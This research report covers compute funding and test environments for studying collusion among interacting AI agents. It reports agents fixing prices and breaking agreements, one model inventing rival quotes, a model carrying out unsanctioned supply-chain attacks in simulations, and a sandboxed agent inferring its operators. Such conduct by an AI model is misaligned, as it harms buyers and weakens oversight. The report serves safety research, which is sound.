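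One of the excellent samples asks for OpenAI tokens to answer queries from the public on a data website. The applicants expected to use 50 million input and 75 million output tokens a month on GPT-4o, and asked for $16,000 for the year. (They put the monthly bill at $1,335. At the prices they quote it comes to $1,375, a small slip in a presentation that tells applicants to "show your math!")

An allocation of $16,000 would pay for 30 of the market experiment's 120 runs on Opus 5.5. If the team spent all 30 on one condition and saw no cartel, it could rule out only cartel rates above about 9.5%. The same sum would pay for 61 runs on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, just enough to rule out rates above 5% in one condition if no cartel appeared. A grant of this size is useful for checking one result on a commercial model, but not for comparing 12 conditions.

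In the other excellent sample, the applicants ask for 50,000 GPU-hours and 25,000 hours on a different kind of chip, to train models about 200 times. They had measured that one training run took about 500 hours on an A100, an Nvidia GPU released in 2020, and that the newer H100 was about twice as fast. Michael and Middelkoop contrast this with a weaker request for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The weaker request cites earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but does not show how many the applicants planned to run.

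The market team can make the same kind of calculation. A model carries out about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, that is 140 billion operations per token. In the cheaper version of the experiment the agents read and write 10.8 billion tokens, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 can manage about 10¹⁵ a second at best. If it averages a fifth of that, the experiment takes

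1.5 × 10²¹ / (2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.5 million seconds, or about 2,100 GPU-hours.

It would take about 4,200 A100-hours, at half the speed. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, the run involves 120 billion tokens and would take about 47,000 A100-hours without caching.

| | Cheaper version of the market | Every agent reads every other |
|---|---|---|
| Bill on Claude Opus 5.5 | $62,400 | $499,200 |
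| Share of it that $16,000 covers | 26% | 3% |
| A100-hours with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4,200 | 47,000 |
| Times that 50,000 A100-hours covers it | 12 | 1 |

These figures are rough. The assumption that GPUs run at a fifth of their peak speed could easily be off by a factor of two or more, but the difference between the two kinds of grant is much larger than that. NAIRR's GPU-hours could support a serious multi-agent experiment on an open-weight model, while its credits, if the $16,000 sample is typical, would cover only a small part of one on a commercial model.

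### Many models at once

GPU-hours measure the amount of work, but a market with several models also needs enough GPUs at the same moment. All of a model's parameters have to fit in memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to one byte each, needs at least 13 of these GPUs. Four such models would need at least 52, before counting the memory that holds the agents' conversations.

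The machines that Dahan and colleagues list vary a lot in how many recent GPUs they have. Vista, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, has the most, with 608. DeltaAI at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications has 456, the new part of Expanse in San Diego has 136, and the new parts of Anvil at Purdue and Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh have 80 each. Together they have 1,360. Four models with a trillion parameters each would take up two thirds of Anvil's 80, and could not run at all on the 48 older GPUs of Lonestar-6.

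These figures are for whole machines, which researchers from other programmes also use. Even if NAIRR had sole use of all 1,360 GPUs and ran them continuously, they would provide 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 238 projects of 50,000 GPU-hours each.

Supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue, starting each one when enough GPUs become free and stopping it at a time limit. That works well for training a single model, but a market can't open until all its models are running, and if one reaches its time limit, the others keep trading without part of the population. The market team would benefit from requesting reserved time in the part of its proposal on support, and from saving the market's state after every round so that it can restart.

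### Is anyone using NAIRR to study interacting agents?

NSF's public accounts do not show how many NAIRR projects concern AI safety. Its announcement of the Operations Center gave a total of over 800 research projects but no count for safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, on crop pests, radiotherapy, hidden malicious code from AI coding assistants, the internal workings of language models, and a simulated environment in which AI systems untie knots. The projects on malicious code and language models have an obvious connection to AI safety, but none of the five involves agents that interact.

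Five showcase projects out of hundreds are weak evidence of what the rest are about. NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and resources of every project it supports, so anyone could find out by reading the list. Searching for the word "agent" would not be enough, because the word also appears in chemistry and medicine, and a study of collusion might never use it.

There is no sign in the NAIRR pilot's focus areas or review criteria of a share set aside for safety, and the wording on safety has become less prominent. In May 2024, one focus area was research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). By September 2025, the nearest equivalent combined AI methods for scientific discovery with AI "interpretability, security and trust". A study of cartels among sales agents would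 still fit under trust or security, and the pilot may consider projects outside its focus areas as a second priority. But the study would compete on the same terms as proposals in fields such as medical imaging and crop science.

A small reservation would make a noticeable difference. If NAIRR set aside 1% of those 11.9 million GPU-hours for multi-agent safety, researchers would have 119,000 GPU-hours a year. By the estimate above, that would be enough for over 50 experiments the size of the market that needs less compute, with a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s. The field might struggle at first to produce that many good proposals, so the case for reserving more is weak until someone has counted the demand.

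### Access to the inside of a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by NSF, lets researchers at other institutions examine the internal computations of large open-weight models without hosting the models themselves. NSF says the fabric will use NAIRR resources and run on DeltaAI.

Hosting large models is an obstacle for researchers. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, needs 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or at least 11 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The Fabric keeps a model loaded and shares it among many users. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change while the model processes a text, and the service runs the program and returns the results. Most commercial services, by contrast, return only the model's text and perhaps some probabilities.

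A probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as its input, could help the market team tell collusion from coincidence where the transcripts are unclear. The team could train the probe on markets in which it had instructed some sellers to collude, then apply it to markets without such instructions. A probe can pick up the wrong signal, such as the word "agreement" in the instructions, so the team would have to test it on cases where the right answer is known and the wording is different.

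The team would not need to run the whole market through the Fabric. With an open-weight model, it could run the experiment on any machine, save the transcripts, and later feed selected turns back into the same model, which would reproduce nearly the same internal values. Ten thousand turns would come to 45 million tokens, under half a percent of the whole experiment. But to change a seller's internal values during the market and see how the others respond, the team would need live access on every turn the seller takes, and a shared service might be too slow or too busy for that.

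### Programmes in Britain, the EU and Canada

Britain has a larger number of recent GPUs at one site than NAIRR has across all its listed machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest part of the UK's AI Research Resource, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. The market team's 50,000 GPU-hours would take just over nine hours on the full machine. A second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030.

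UK AISI has priority access to these machines, while NAIRR gives safety research no such priority. This benefits the institute's staff and the researchers who work with it. Other university groups apply through the general calls for UK researchers and smaller companies, with no guaranteed time for safety work.

The EU's programme is larger and has a more commercial purpose. By October 2025 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, had selected 19 AI Factories. Each is meant mainly for start-ups and small companies, and offers access to a supercomputer and staff who help people use it. The biggest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GPUs. For scientists, the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025. It has €107 million from the EU's research budget to bring together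 computing, data, funding and researchers. A European version of the market study would probably fit better in RAISE than in an AI Factory, unless a company that sells trading agents joined the study.

Canada funds computing and AI safety research through separate programmes. Its government announced a C$2 billion computing strategy in December 2024, with up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for private data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the part of the institute's programme that funds outside researchers. A Canadian team might therefore have to get a research grant from one body and computing time from another.

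National eligibility rules make it harder to collect the large samples this field needs, but open-weight models offer a partial solution. Teams in Bristol, San Diego and Toronto could each use their own country's allocation to run the same market on the same version of a model, then pool the results. If each team contributed 20 runs of one condition, together they would have the 60 that the market team needs to rule out a cartel rate above 5%. They would have to agree on the software and settings in advance, and compare results between sites before combining them.

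### Can public machines answer questions about closed models?

The strongest objection to public computing is that the most capable models will never run on it, because their developers do not release the parameters. If most agents in real marketplaces are built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, researchers who do a thousand runs on an open-weight model may be studying agents that few sellers use.

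This objection is correct for public machines but weaker for public programmes, which can also pay for access. NAIRR's partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* lists credits for both companies' models among the pilot's main attractions. The size of the grants and the developers' rules of use limit this access, and the rules apply even when the credits are free.

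Supporters of open-weight research reply that the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in late 2025. The estimate changes with each major release and depends on the tests used. If the lag stays at a few months, it is shorter than many academic projects. A team that applied to NAIRR in October, started in January and published in the autumn would be reporting on models about a year old, whether they were open or closed.

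However, lag is the wrong measure for much multi-agent research. It compares what models can do, whereas the market team wants to know what they choose to do when a cartel would be profitable. Cooperation seems to depend more on a model's developer than on its ability, so an open-weight model that matches last spring's Claude on mathematics may still bargain quite differently from any Claude. The months-behind argument works for risks that depend mainly on ability, such as whether agents can hide messages from a monitor. For risks that depend on disposition, the team has to test how well a capable open-weight model represents other developers' models.

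The second reply is more convincing. With the parameters in hand, a researcher can do experiments that a closed service usually makes impossible:

- read and change the model's internal values in the middle of a negotiation;
- train one seller to collude and measure whether honest sellers follow it;
- compare versions of the model from before and after its safety training, where the developer has released both.

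The second of these is especially useful for studying multi-agent risks. A team that waits for a cartel to form naturally may need hundreds of runs to see a few. If it trains one seller to propose cartels, it can learn from far fewer runs whether a monitor catches them, whether other sellers join in and how many sellers it takes to move prices. Such experiments don't show how often cartels would form among agents that hadn't been trained to propose them. Some commercial services let customers train a model further, but they may refuse training data that teaches the model to break the law.

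NSF is also contributing $75 million to fully open models for scientific research, two and a half times what Congress gave the NAIRR pilot for 2026. The Allen Institute for AI is developing the models, with another $77 million from Nvidia. The institute released its earlier fully open models with their training data and code as well as their parameters. That kind of access would let researchers look for the origins of a tendency to collude, for instance by removing texts about price-fixing from the data and retraining a small model. The new models are for fields such as biology and materials science, so they may not negotiate very well.

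With an allocation of 50,000 A100-hours and $16,000 in credits, the market team could run all 12 conditions on an open-weight model, repeating each 100 times instead of ten, for about 42,000 GPU-hours. From these runs, it could learn which conditions matter and study the mechanism. It could then spend the credits on 30 runs with Opus 5.5, 15 in the condition where cartels formed most often and 15 in the one where they formed least often.

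If the open-weight sellers formed cartels in most runs of the first condition and the Opus sellers formed none in 15, the team would know that its open-weight results do not carry over to Opus, since 15 runs without a cartel rule out rates above about 18%. To detect a smaller difference, the team would need several times as many credits, or a developer willing to run the remaining markets itself.

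## Which shared test environments exist for interacting agents, and how far can their results be trusted?

So far, the market team plans to write its own market software. A shared environment in which agents already trade would spare the team that work and make its results easier for others to check. The most ambitious one, the Arena, is being built in Britain and will not open until early 2027. It is part of Scaling Trust, a programme for which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has set aside £49.8 million. Smaller environments are already in use, and in one, agents have agreed on prices and then broken the agreement.

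### What Scaling Trust pays for

ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes a world in which each person's agent holds private information and deals with agents it has no reason to trust. ARIA wants these agents to negotiate and keep agreements without leaking what they know. For example, a patient's agent might prove one fact about a health record to a researcher's agent without sharing the record. The thesis leaves it to the AI industry to make agents more capable and better aligned, and argues that work on coordination can start before the industry has finished.

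ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has three tracks. The tooling track pays for open-source software that turns a user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiates with other agents, picks a suitable cryptographic method and reports back to the user. The fundamental research track funds work on the theory behind such tools, including proofs of what agents can and cannot do securely. In the third track, the Arena, contestants will try out the results on each other. ARIA planned to fund four to six tooling teams at £200,000 to £2 million each, along with three research centres and four to 12 other research teams (*Scaling Trust Call for proposals*, 2026).

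ARIA paid for 14 short projects between December 2025 and February 2026, some of them on the design of the Arena. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one project, in which Samuele Marro and his colleagues studied whether agents that don't trust each other can draw up a contract and stick to it.

Foreign researchers can apply to ARIA's current call, but not for time on NAIRR's machines. The call offers £100,000 to £3 million per team, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026 (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). The market team might still struggle to fit the call, because ARIA removed "AI game theory" from its core research topics in February 2026. The team would have to present a proposal about cartels as a study of security or negotiation, or compete for the money that ARIA keeps for open-ended ideas.

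### How the Arena will score agents

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on the Arena describes a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines, and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses; BT6, a group of specialists in attacking AI systems; and Amodo Design, an engineering firm.

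ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which invited bids to build the Arena, distinguishes benchmarks from challenges. A benchmark tests one agent, or part of one, on a particular skill, and anyone can download and run it on their own computer. A challenge is a live session between several agents, each of which has a task and a set of security policies to follow. The agents get separate scores for utility (how well they completed the task) and security (how well they followed the policies). ARIA also plans to record what each agent spent and how well it does across different challenges.

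One challenge under consideration shows why there are two scores. In it, two companies' agents each hold a customer list. They earn points for finding the customers they have in common and lose points if either learns anything else about the other's list. Sending over the whole list completes the task but breaks the policy, while refusing to talk does the reverse. The best strategy is a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which reveals only the overlap. The challenge would not mention this method, so the agents would have to realize on their own that they need it.

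ARIA has not settled how to turn the two scores into a winner, and the choice matters. Here are three imaginary agents with scores between 0 and 1:

| Agent | Utility | Security | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.475 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.490 |
| Silent | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The eager agent wins if ARIA adds the scores, but the balanced one wins if ARIA multiplies them. Contestants will build whichever kind of agent the rule rewards. ARIA's idea of plotting both scores on one graph lets researchers read them separately, but someone still has to decide who gets the prize.

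Neither score would necessarily reveal a cartel. Two sales agents that agreed to raise their prices could complete their tasks, leak no data and get full marks. A challenge would detect the collusion only if its designers had written a policy against price-fixing or counted the buyers' losses. The thesis lists among its open worries that agents with a knowledge of cryptography might "collude and cartelise against humans". The market team could propose a challenge on collusion, because ARIA wants outsiders to be able to add challenges, though it keeps the final say over which ones run.

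### Prizes and records

ARIA has set aside an initial £8 million for prizes. It tentatively plans to split £250,000 among the active challenges every quarter and to award a £1 million grand prize each season. With four seasons a year, that comes to £5 million a year, so the initial pool would last about 19 months.

A large prize can go to a lucky agent rather than a reliable one. Suppose a steady agent scores 70 in every session, while a risky one scores 90 a fifth of the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 50. If 20 teams enter risky agents and each plays once, the chance that at least one scores 90 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, so the winner would almost certainly be an agent that averages 20 points less than the steady one. If ARIA averaged ten sessions for each agent, a risky agent would have to score 90 in at least seven of them to beat the steady one, and the chance that any of the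 20 did so would be below 2%. ARIA says that it may repeat challenges for statistical reasons, and this example suggests that it should always do so before awarding the grand prize.

Budgets could also distort the rankings. Contestants will run their own agents, and ARIA explicitly does not promise fairness between teams with different hardware or computing budgets. Without the credits and hardware kits that the thesis proposes for smaller teams, a team's rank may partly reflect how many tokens it could afford.

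The records may be more useful to researchers than the rankings. ARIA intends to release all results, including transcripts, under a permissive licence. The thesis suggests releasing them after 60 days by default, with exceptions for dangerous vulnerabilities. ARIA also wants contestants to publish their agents after they finish competing. The market team could search the transcripts for cartels that nobody had planned to study.

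A competition is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. If cartels formed more often among teams that used private messages, the messages might have caused them, or the cause might have been an aggressive model that ambitious teams chose along with private messages. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign conditions at random. They could do that with the Arena's software, which ARIA expects to release under an open-source licence, although the builders may keep ownership of tools they already had.

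The physical site also limits the number of observations. The building contract can last up to three years, or 12 quarterly seasons. If each season counts as one run of the small economy and no cartel forms in any season, the results would rule out only cartel rates above about 22%. ARIA will need simulated versions of the economy to measure how often rare failures occur.

### Why the opening moved to 2027

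ARIA's early documents give slightly different launch dates for the Arena. In the February call, the Arena was due to be live by the fourth quarter of 2026. The March timetable scheduled a first public version for July to September and a full launch for October. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), which advertised the contract to build the Arena, gave the third quarter as the launch date, probably referring to the first public version. ARIA now gives early 2027, a delay of one quarter from the planned full launch or two from the planned first public version.

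A late start probably contributed. Prototyping was due to begin in May, but ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which covers new contracts worth more than £25,000, lists none with Andon Labs, BT6 or Amodo Design from April to June. The plan has also become harder to carry out. In March ARIA wanted to open a digital Arena first, add simulations of physical tasks, and bring in robots and sensors later where they justified the extra effort. It now plans a physical site. ARIA has published an initial specification, and its staff built a small online demonstration earlier in the year, but the Arena has produced no results yet.

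### Vending machines that compete

The best indication of what the Arena might find comes from Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs, one of the Arena's builders, already runs. An agent gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the headline score is an average over five runs, and that this version added complications such as hostile suppliers and delays.

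Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these businesses in the same place. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. In the July 2026 round, each agent knew that its rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so it could not tell which models they were. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with about $3,200.

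Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says that all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

If the three machines shared the customers equally at $2.15, each would earn a third of the 65-cent margin, or about 22 cents for every bottle sold on the street. If Sol cut its price to $2.14 and every customer went to the cheapest machine, it would earn 64 cents for every bottle, nearly tripling its profit, at least until the others responded. Real customers would not all walk to another machine to save a cent, so the gain depends on how the simulation models their choices.

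The case also shows how hard it is to count cartels. A researcher who read the messages would record an agreement to fix prices. One who checked whether the sellers kept the agreement would record a failure. And a customer would still be paying 64 cents above cost. Economists often place a price on a scale between competition and monopoly:

(*p* − *p*ᶜ) / (*p*ᵐ − *p*ᶜ),

where *p* is the actual price, *p*ᶜ the competitive price and *p*ᵐ the price that a single owner of all the machines would choose. If competition would have produced $1.70 and a single owner would have charged $2.30, then $2.14 scores 0.73, which is much closer to monopoly even though the cartel had collapsed. The market team would need to decide in advance which of these outcomes it means by a cartel.

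Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in another round. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In separate simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs. This is enough to show that the behaviour is common in those simulations, but too few runs to give a precise rate (the 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 95%).

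The evidence on which model behaves worst is much weaker. A round with three agents is one observation, and a gap of $400 between the top two could easily be chance. An agent's conduct may also depend on its rivals, so models need to be tested in different combinations. Five models can form ten groups of three, and running each group ten times would take 100 rounds. According to TechFeed, one agent's simulated year takes 60 to 100 million tokens, about as many as a whole run of the market team's experiment with 100 agents. If agents in the Arena use as many, 100 rounds would take 18 to 30 billion tokens, which would cost $72,000 to $120,000 at Opus 5.5's price for input tokens, without caching.

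Outside researchers have little to check these results against. Andon Labs runs the rounds and publishes the scores, and Epoch AI copies its figures from the public leaderboard instead of repeating the runs. Errors can then spread easily. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 beat its competitors with an average of $11,182, but that figure matches the model's average when it ran a business alone. In the Arena, the model came second.

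### Environments that other researchers can run

A team studying markets would learn more from software it could change, such as Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays. Because the researchers know what every simulated customer wants and what each business charges, they can calculate the best set of purchases and measure how far the agents fall short of it.

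The leading models of the time came close to the best result only when the search tool returned ideal matches. All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. This bias could not have shown up in an experiment where agents move in rounds, which is a good argument for running at least a few markets in continuous time. But the models are now old, and the bias could have shrunk or disappeared. Anyone with credits for newer models can check by running the published code.

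Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, is better suited to social situations than to markets. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. That makes it quick to set up a village election or a labour dispute, but the results then depend on the game master as well as the agents. If a persuasive agent gets what it wants, researchers have to check whether it persuaded the other agents or the game master.

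ARIA's request for bids cites a contest that used Concordia to test agents with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. The distinction is useful for the market team because a model that cooperates well with copies of itself may be relying on habits they share, and those habits may fail with another developer's model. The sepsis study, which used the published magelab software, could not reveal such a failure because each team ran on a single model.

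### Measuring collusion as regret

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among language-model agents, starts from tasks in which the agents should all be working together. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the researchers can calculate the value *U*(*a*) of any combination of choices *a*. If *U*\* is the highest value the group could reach, the regret is

*R* = *U*\* − *U*(*a*).

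Suppose three agents divide computing time between the departments of a company. The best division is worth 100 points: 30 to Anna's department, 30 to Ben's and 40 to Carla's. Anna's and Ben's agents secretly agree to favour each other, which raises their departments to 35 points each and cuts Carla's to 10. The total falls to 80, so the regret, which is the company's loss compared with the best division, is 20 points.

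Regret alone does not prove collusion. Three careless agents might produce a division worth 24, 24 and 32, which also adds up to 80. Researchers have to look at who gained and compare the result with runs in which the agents had no chance to conspire. *Colosseum* does this by giving some of the agents a secret channel. Most of the models it tested tended to collude when they had one. Some of this was "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose actions that did the group little harm. Sol's broken price agreement looks similar, and in both cases a monitor that read only the messages would overestimate the damage.

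Any group can apply this measure to a task if it can calculate the best joint outcome, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five options each have about 9.8 million combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but twenty agents have about 95 trillion. Large tasks therefore need either a structure that allows a shortcut or an estimate of the optimum.

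To use the measure in its market, the team would also have to include the buyers' gains in *U*. The best joint outcome for the 50 sellers is a cartel, so if *U* counted only their profits, regret would fall as they colluded. With the buyers' gains included, high prices raise regret when they prevent purchases that would have benefited both sides. If buyers pay more but still buy, the total stays the same, and only the price scale described above would show that money had moved from buyers to sellers.

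### Do the results hold outside the simulation?

The one informative comparison with a real business is Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold some goods below cost. An earlier Claude model had made a profit in most runs of the original Vending-Bench simulation, which had no employees to talk it into discounts.

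Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 draws on lessons from real deployments. That should make it more realistic, but Andon Labs can't use the same deployments to show that the new version predicts well. It would need to make its predictions first, then compare them with results from a shop that didn't inform the design. The office shop also provides no evidence about cartels, because it had no competitors. For prices, the closest real evidence is still the study of German petrol stations.

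A competition that ranks agents by profit probably makes collusion look rarer than it would be in a real market, because a cartel that raises every agent's profit equally leaves the ranking unchanged. If a cartel would raise three agents' profits from $5,000 to $7,000 each, real owners would want the extra $2,000, but agents competing only for first prize would have no reason to form it. Two of them might still collude against the third.

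A fixed closing date has a similar effect. Suppose *n* equal sellers share a monopoly profit π in every period, and each values the next period's profit at δ times the present one. A seller who keeps the agreement for ever earns (π/*n*) / (1 − δ). One who undercuts the others earns about π once and then nothing, because the cartel collapses. Keeping the agreement pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*,

which is two thirds for three sellers. But if everyone knows that the simulation ends after a year, nobody has a future to protect on the last day. Each seller should then undercut on that day, which removes the reason to behave on the day before, and so on back to the start. People often cooperate in such games anyway, and language models may too, but a market with no known end gives a cartel a better chance. The market team could test this cheaply by hiding the number of turns from half its agents.

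Other features push the results towards misconduct. Andon Labs instructs its agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, an instruction few shop owners would give an employee without mentioning the law. Red teams will also raise the rate of misconduct, because they will be far more common in the Arena than in ordinary trade. For example, an agent might leak data in 30% of its sessions with attackers and 1% of its sessions with honest partners. If half its partners in the Arena were attackers, it would leak in 15.5% of sessions. In a market where one partner in a thousand was an attacker, it would leak in about 1.03%. Researchers could correct for this difference if ARIA published separate results for each kind of partner. The corrected figure may still be too low, because attackers in the real world can seek out the agents that leak most.

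In an earlier round of Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 even though it dealt more honestly with suppliers and customers. Opus invented rival quotes to use against its suppliers and refused every refund, while GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid refunds. However, GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels. A competition can therefore favour both honest dealing and collusion, and a single score for "good behaviour" would hide the difference.

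Open-world evaluations, such as the app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, are good for finding details that a simulation's designer could easily leave out, such as the cost of waiting for Apple's review. They are much less useful for estimating how often something happens. The agent in the app experiment also faced no rival agents.

The market team could combine the two methods. It would first use its simulation to find the conditions in which cartels form most and least often, then repeat those conditions in *Magentic Marketplace*, which has different software and customers, to check whether the finding depended on details of the simulation. It would then write down a prediction, such as that publishing every sale lowers prices by at least 5%, and test it in a small real market with consenting buyers and a limit on each participant's losses. One such market would not establish a general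 rate, but if prices rose instead, the team would have good reason to distrust its simulation, and the records might show what the simulation had left out.

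## What do national AI safety institutes build and study?

A national AI safety institute belongs to a government and sells no agents of its own, so it has a better chance than a university team of persuading two competing developers to hand over unreleased agents for a joint market test. But so far, the institutes have published much more on testing one agent than on testing several together.

### How an institute works

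UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no law gives it the power to demand a model or block a release. techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, explained that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would give early warning of possible harm, and that developers would still decide what to release.

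The institute therefore depends on agreements with developers, who can later refuse to cooperate. *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute's list of its posts since February 2024, includes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026.

Commercial secrecy and national security limit what the institute can publish, but it still publishes results that developers may not like. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also disclosed an incident in its own testing. Outsiders can't see what it has held back, so its publications are a better guide to its research interests than to all its findings.

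By May 2024 UK AISI had over 30 technical researchers. The market team's $62,400 experiment would cost less than a thousandth of the taskforce's original £100 million. If UK AISI has not run such an experiment, limited staff time, the need for developers' consent and other priorities are likelier reasons than cost.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The new name reflects its remit, which centres on standards and security. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate. It also tests models by agreement with developers.

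Other countries have placed their institutes in different kinds of organisation. Australia's and Canada's are in government departments, Japan's is in a public agency for information technology, Korea's is in a state research institute and Singapore's is in a university. Korea's has the clearest legal basis, because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. Some, including Canada's, have modest budgets. Australia's government promised A$29.9 million to set up its institute, and the size of that budget may be one reason the institute commissioned its first study from outside.

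### The tools UK AISI gives away

The UK AI Security Institute's main contribution to shared infrastructure is Inspect, free software for testing AI models that it released in May 2024 and develops with Meridian Labs. According to the *Inspect* documentation, the software works with over 20 model providers and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

Every test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of problems, a "solver" that produces an answer to each problem, and a scorer that grades the answers. In one example, the dataset describes a computer system with a secret text hidden in it. The solver is an agent that can run commands on that system, and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains the text. A researcher can repeat the test on another company's model by changing the model's name in a single command.

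Many other testing organizations use Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Any multi-agent feature that UK AISI adds to Inspect therefore reaches many laboratories at once.

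The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025. When an agent writes a program, the toolkit runs it in a sandbox and sends the output back to the model. Researchers can use containers, which share part of the host computer's operating system, or full virtual machines, which are more isolated but use more computing resources. A sandboxed agent can still learn about its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

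The Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, covers what a testing organisation needs besides Inspect. It has five layers:

- Evaluate: the testing framework itself;
- Isolate: containment that matches the risk of the work;
- Connect: a point between researchers and model providers where the organisation can record calls and control costs;
- Run: the machines, data and computing that a researcher works with;
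- Scale: supercomputers for hosting the largest open-weight models.

Connect would be the most useful layer for the market team, because the team sends its 2.4 million turns to several companies and a faulty loop could use up the budget overnight. The playbook links to open-source code where UK AISI has released it, but some layers are advice rather than software.

Some of the smaller tools also suit experiments on groups. The institute's optstop keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise. If cartels formed in all of the first ten runs of one market condition, researchers could use the remaining runs for a condition where the result is less certain. Inspect Scout and Transect help researchers work through long transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* standardises tests of hacking ability, but there is no equivalent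 for markets or negotiations.

### How to test two agents in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Multi Agent* documentation describes three ways of combining agents. With `handoff()`, a supervising agent passes the conversation to a specialist, which can read the whole history and add to it. With `as_tool()`, the supervisor sends the specialist one piece of text and gets back only its final message. With `run()`, the researcher's code controls which agent acts and when.

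The first two suit a team with a boss but fit a market badly, because a market's agents have different owners and secrets. Suppose a seller's conversation includes the lowest price its owner would accept. If the seller used `handoff()` to reach a buyer, the buyer could read that price unless the researcher had written a filter to remove it. With `as_tool()`, the price would stay private, but the buyer could act only when the seller called it.

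So a test of price-fixing between two drinks sellers should use `run()`. The researcher would:

1. Write the scenario as a sample, Inspect's word for one entry in the dataset. It might say that each bottle costs $1.50, that the market lasts 20 rounds and that most customers prefer the cheaper seller.
2. Create the two sellers with `react()`, Inspect's built-in agent, which reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Each seller gets its own instructions, its own model and, in some conditions, a tool for writing to the other.
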